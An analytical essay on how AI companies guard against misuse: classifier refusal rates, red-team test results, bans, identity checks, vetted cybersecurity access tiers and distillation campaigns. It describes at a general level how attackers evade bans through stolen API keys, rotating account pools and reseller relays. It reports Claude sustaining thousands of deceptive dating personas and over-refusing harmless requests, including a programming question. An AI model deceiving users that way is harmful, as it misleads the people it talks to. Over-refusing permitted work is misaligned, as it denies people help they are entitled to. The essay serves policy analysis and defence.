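OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several similar layers. A fast classifier picks out messages related to biology or chemistry, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the response. In higher-risk uses, classifiers that read Astra's activations can also pause an answer while another check decides whether it may continue. OpenAI also trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests or answer only the safe part. It trains the model and the classifiers separately so that they are less likely to share weaknesses.

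SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, tested the protected version of Astra. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many got through. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Astra would probably refuse less than 4.7% of ordinary requests, since a test like this is likely to focus on biology. Not every answer that gets through is useful to an attacker, because SecureBio had noted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary greatly in risk.

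### From test results to real attacks

Developers can measure how often attacks succeed in tests because they choose the attacks and can repeat them, but the result depends heavily on which attacks they choose. In OpenAI's regular test of severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time. It refused only 10.3% of another set of severe requests, which automated attackers had written to beat earlier GPT models. Astra scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests. That is a large improvement, but the tests don't measure how well Astra will resist attacks that nobody has invented yet.

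Dangerous requests in real traffic are much harder to count. A student, a novelist and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin, and the company cannot see their intentions. Investigating flagged accounts would help to tell them apart, but it would miss any attacker whom the classifier never flagged. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of queries, but this figure does not measure how many queries were attempts at misuse.

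The effect on real-world risk is even harder to measure because such attacks are so rare. If AI-assisted attacks would happen once every 20 years without classifiers, there would be a 95% chance of no attack in any given year even if the classifiers did nothing.

Developers estimate the effect of these classifiers by considering what an attacker would need. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker must complete a series of independent steps and the classifiers make help with each step less reliable. They suggest that the classifiers could make success several orders of magnitude less likely when there are many steps, though they call the model illustrative.

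An example with assumed numbers shows both the appeal and the weakness of this reasoning. Suppose a novice has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 steps with full help from AI, and a 77% chance with the patchier help that gets past a filter. The chance of completing all 20 falls from 36% to 0.5%. But if the novice can try each step three times, with the same chance each time, the chance of completing all 20 is nearly 100% with full help and still 78% with patchy help. The filter's benefit therefore depends greatly on how expensive, slow or conspicuous a failed attempt is.

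OpenAI also relies on the idea that an attacker would need a lot of help. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI's research suggests that someone making a biological weapon would have to keep asking for information over weeks or months. This gives the company time to notice a pattern and intervene, even if a few answers get through. OpenAI says that its refusals, blocks and bans create "meaningful friction", which is a more modest claim than saying they prevent attacks.

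*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says the company considered the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it lists include classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the model. The risk rating is an expert judgement about all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the classifiers contribute.

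Laboratory trials could provide better evidence by randomly assigning novices to use a filtered model, an unfiltered one or no AI while they attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills. Written tests can't replace such trials. Astra answered 56% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, compared with an average of 22% for human specialists, but someone can know why an experiment failed and still lack the skill to carry it out. OpenAI has used laboratory studies in earlier assessments and says further ones could change its conclusion about how dangerous Astra's abilities are.

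### The limits set by freely downloadable models

Someone Claude refuses to help can switch to an open-weight model. If that model can give the same help, the filter on Claude provides little protection.

Anthropic answers that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own model, but Bengio and colleagues also found that open-weight models were behind, though by less than a year.

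Because the gap is so short, the protection is temporary. Once an open-weight model is as good at biology as Fable 5, a filter on Fable 5 will prevent little misuse, because people it blocks can use the open-weight model instead. The delay is valuable if governments and companies use it to strengthen other defences, such as checks on who orders dangerous genetic material.

The gap between closed and open models also affects how much the filter hinders scientists. If Fable 5 refuses a virologist's question that an open-weight model can answer, the refusal hardly affects her work, but it also does little to stop an attacker. A refusal may prevent much more harm when only Fable 5 can answer, though it then holds back her research too. This is a good reason to put the strictest filters on the newest models and relax them as open-weight models catch up. Fable 5's fallback to the weaker Opus 5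 follows similar logic, since it withholds only the help that Opus 5 can't give.

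## Account bans and identity checks against misuse

A security engineer may ask a chatbot for code that breaks into her own company's software, to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. A criminal attacking that software needs the same code. As with requests about biology, a classifier that reads only the request can't tell the two people apart, so AI companies also use safeguards that depend on who is asking.

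The companies' reports show that bans have interrupted serious attacks, though sometimes only after the attackers had stolen a lot of data. The reports don't show whether misuse is rising or falling. Well-funded actors seem to replace banned accounts easily. Limiting the strongest AI abilities to vetted users looks more promising, but it shuts out some honest people.

### How safeguards on accounts work

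A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in an hour or a day. This slows automated abuse, but someone with many accounts can spread the requests among them.

Monitoring many conversations together can reveal harm that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks, these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio had told these users that everyone on the apps was human. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all of those Anthropic sampled.

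Once a company finds such an operation, it can ban the accounts and warn other companies or the police. A ban alone is a weak punishment if the user can open a new account in five minutes. Identity checks make it harder to return, so Anthropic requires them when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, such as Russia or Iran. It bans users who fail the check.

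Criminals can avoid both bans and identity checks by stealing an API key, a code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Their requests then appear to come from a legitimate business. One French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media.

### Who gets the stronger cybersecurity tools

OpenAI's scheme for vetted security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Anthropic has a similar scheme with three tiers. The table summarizes both schemes as described by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

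| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Analysing malware, assessing flaws, checking repairs, responding to attacks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized security assessments and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized break-in tests and writing code that exploits flaws |
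| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |

People don't need approval to have a chatbot review their code or fix known flaws. Approval reduces refusals for more sensitive work, but only on systems the user owns or has permission to test. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier.

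The two companies treat individuals differently. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier, so an independent researcher can at least apply to use its strongest model for defensive work.

Anthropic at first restricted access much more tightly, offering Mythos to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. The company explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had yet to develop safeguards strong and precise enough for a wider release. It later released Fable, a filtered version of the same model, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still describes this arrangement, in which vetted users get the same model as the public but with fewer restrictions.

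Individuals must show Anthropic a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations that want Red Team Access must meet more requirements. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

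Some evidence suggests that restricting access works. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, the period its September 2026 report covers. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and never reached it. But the restricted models were available for only part of the reporting period, and Mythos had few users whose accounts an attacker could steal. There will be more such accounts as access widens. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

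### How far attackers got before the bans

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Their activities included scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns and governments' attempts to control their populations.

Evidence from outside ChatGPT helped OpenAI identify who was behind some of the accounts. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a cluster of accounts matched groups that two security firms were already tracking, and someone had reportedly used one account's email address to send phishing messages. OpenAI linked other accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. This evidence is a good reason to trust the identifications, but it also suggests that a company will more easily recognise attackers whom others already know.

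The most serious case in Anthropic's September report involves a suspected Russian state espionage group that used AI at every stage of its operations. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, copied email from at least eight organizations, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic's intervention ended the group's use of the Claude accounts involved, but may not have ended its spying, since the group still had the stolen data and could switch to other models.

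Anthropic also banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They had taken more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. They also used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic's Defense Access tier requires organizations to replace keys at least every seven days, which would have limited the thieves to a week at most unless they stole the new key too. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

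A 2026 case from OpenAI suggests that a refusal may achieve little by itself. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the operator's activity was not always limited to one AI model. The same user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much larger set of covert operations, and those reports may have helped OpenAI's investigators.

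In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Such an exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says its discovery may have prevented that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on breach investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant and on activity in Gemini, so Google can find attackers who never used Gemini. The company also disables malicious Gemini accounts.

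The companies' view of how much AI helps attackers has changed. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods, not to gain new abilities. By September 2026, Anthropic described lone attackers sustaining campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Both accounts could be right, given how much the models improved in between. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so those cases can't establish what a typical attacker gains.

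### Why ban counts are not misuse rates

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Source and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
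| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic's account bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, but this doesn't show that misuse doubled. The figures don't include the number of harmful uses or the total number of uses, so they can't be used to calculate a misuse rate. They also combine very different offences, such as hacking and using Claude from an unsupported country. One group can account for thousands of bans if it keeps opening new accounts.

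The number of bans depends on how many accounts people misuse and how many of those the company detects. Suppose attackers use 2,000 accounts on a service and the company detects and bans 20% of them, or 400. Six months later, attackers use only 1,600 accounts, but with better monitoring the company detects and bans 50% of them, or 800. Bans have doubled, although misuse has fallen by a fifth and the number of undetected attacker accounts has halved, from 1,600 to 800. An outsider who sees only the bans would probably think the service had become more dangerous.

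Better detection could also explain much of the rise in Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic reported 613 items in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, it described matching uploads against known images. For the second, it also mentioned classifiers, which can find images that nobody has catalogued. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from better detection.

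Even detailed statistics on banned accounts can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, compared with 56% from the next six. It believes attackers became more dangerous, and that may well be true, but the sample includes only accounts with enough evidence for a thorough assessment, so investigators may also have become better at documenting complex attacks.

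A company could estimate how much misuse it misses by paying outsiders to run harmless imitation attacks from ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team. Publishing the share detected would help readers interpret the next rise or fall in bans, although the result would cover only the kinds of attack the testers imitated.

### Did bans stop the distillation campaigns?

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but American AI companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

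Account rules are hard to enforce against these campaigns because the accused companies have money, engineers and a strong reason to persist. The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries, called transfer stations, that disguise where requests come from. If an American company blocks one route, software can automatically switch to another.

Anthropic's figures suggest that bans did not stop DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three appear again in Anthropic's September report. By then, Anthropic had attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

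Alibaba's campaign was larger still, at more than 151 million exchanges in three months. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Better detection could explain some of the increase since February, but not how Alibaba continued after the ban.

Rate limits would not have helped much either. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives Anthropic's earlier count for Alibaba as 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary customer could easily exceed.

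Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in presenting their progress as theft. The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' data.

Making a model less useful to copy seems to have worked better in one case. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI's researchers then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use.

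The intermediaries are another possible target. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue illegal resellers. There are many of them, though estimates differ greatly. Markovic (2026) is headlined *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, but the article's summary mentions more than 10,800.

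Some Chinese companies don't need an intermediary. The Taiwanese report cites the Financial Times, which found that OpenAI and Google legally serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. An identity check would not block these subsidiaries, even if it identified them correctly.

### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about one for every 850 it imposed. The number of mistaken bans is probably much higher, because only 52,000 people appealed. Many wrongly banned users may have opened another account or moved to a competitor instead.

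If banned users who didn't appeal had been as likely to deserve their accounts back as those who did, Anthropic would have made about 47,000 mistaken bans in those six months. This estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because wrongly banned users have the most reason to appeal, while criminals with many throwaway accounts have little reason to defend each one. But Anthropic decides the appeals itself, and a reviewer who trusts the original detection may reject some valid ones. Having outsiders review a random sample of bans, whether or not the user appealed, would produce a much better estimate.

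Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google are hard to find, but OpenAI has described one fault in its verification process. The company afterwards removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individuals and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI's support staff can't override or explain a failed identity check.

Wrongly reporting a user to other companies or the police can do more damage than wrongly banning them. If companies share lists of suspicious users, one company's error could lock someone out of several chatbots. A report to the police could lead to an investigation of an innocent person, and a successful appeal to the AI company wouldn't necessarily end it. Anthropic's appeal figures cover only bans, so they don't show how often its reports to the authorities are wrong.

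### Privacy and exclusion

These safeguards require companies to know more about their users. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. A penetration tester's conversations might describe every unrepaired flaw in a hospital's network, so the stored data can become a target for hackers. Governments can also demand data. Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 US national security demands in 2024.

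Monitoring also exposes the work of people who have done nothing dangerous. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The few exceptions may have justified the search, but a foreign company also examined the other researchers' unpublished work.

Identity checks can exclude honest people, such as refugees without passports, more effectively than criminals, who may use someone else's documents. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere. These rules protect powerful accounts from theft but are a bigger obstacle for a volunteer who maintains free software than for a bank.

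Governments can exclude much larger groups of users. In June 2026, the US government banned foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. Techzine reported that the restrictions had also affected European participants in Project Glasswing. Such a ban can exclude defenders because of their nationality, even if they pass every check of skill and honesty.

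Even fair rules give AI companies a good deal of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms now compete partly on which models they can use. A new testing firm may need a record of good work to get access, but without access its work may not be good enough to compete. Anthropic reduces this problem by offering small firms a separate route and letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but firms less than a year old can't use the separate route.

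Identity checks also burden people who never meant to do security work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, asked Claude to find interesting patterns in the new settings of a common programming tool. Claude blocked the request and referred him to the verification scheme. It is reasonable to ask for a passport before helping someone write an attack on a power grid, but if questions like Helton's also require one, fixing the filter is more important than vetting the user.
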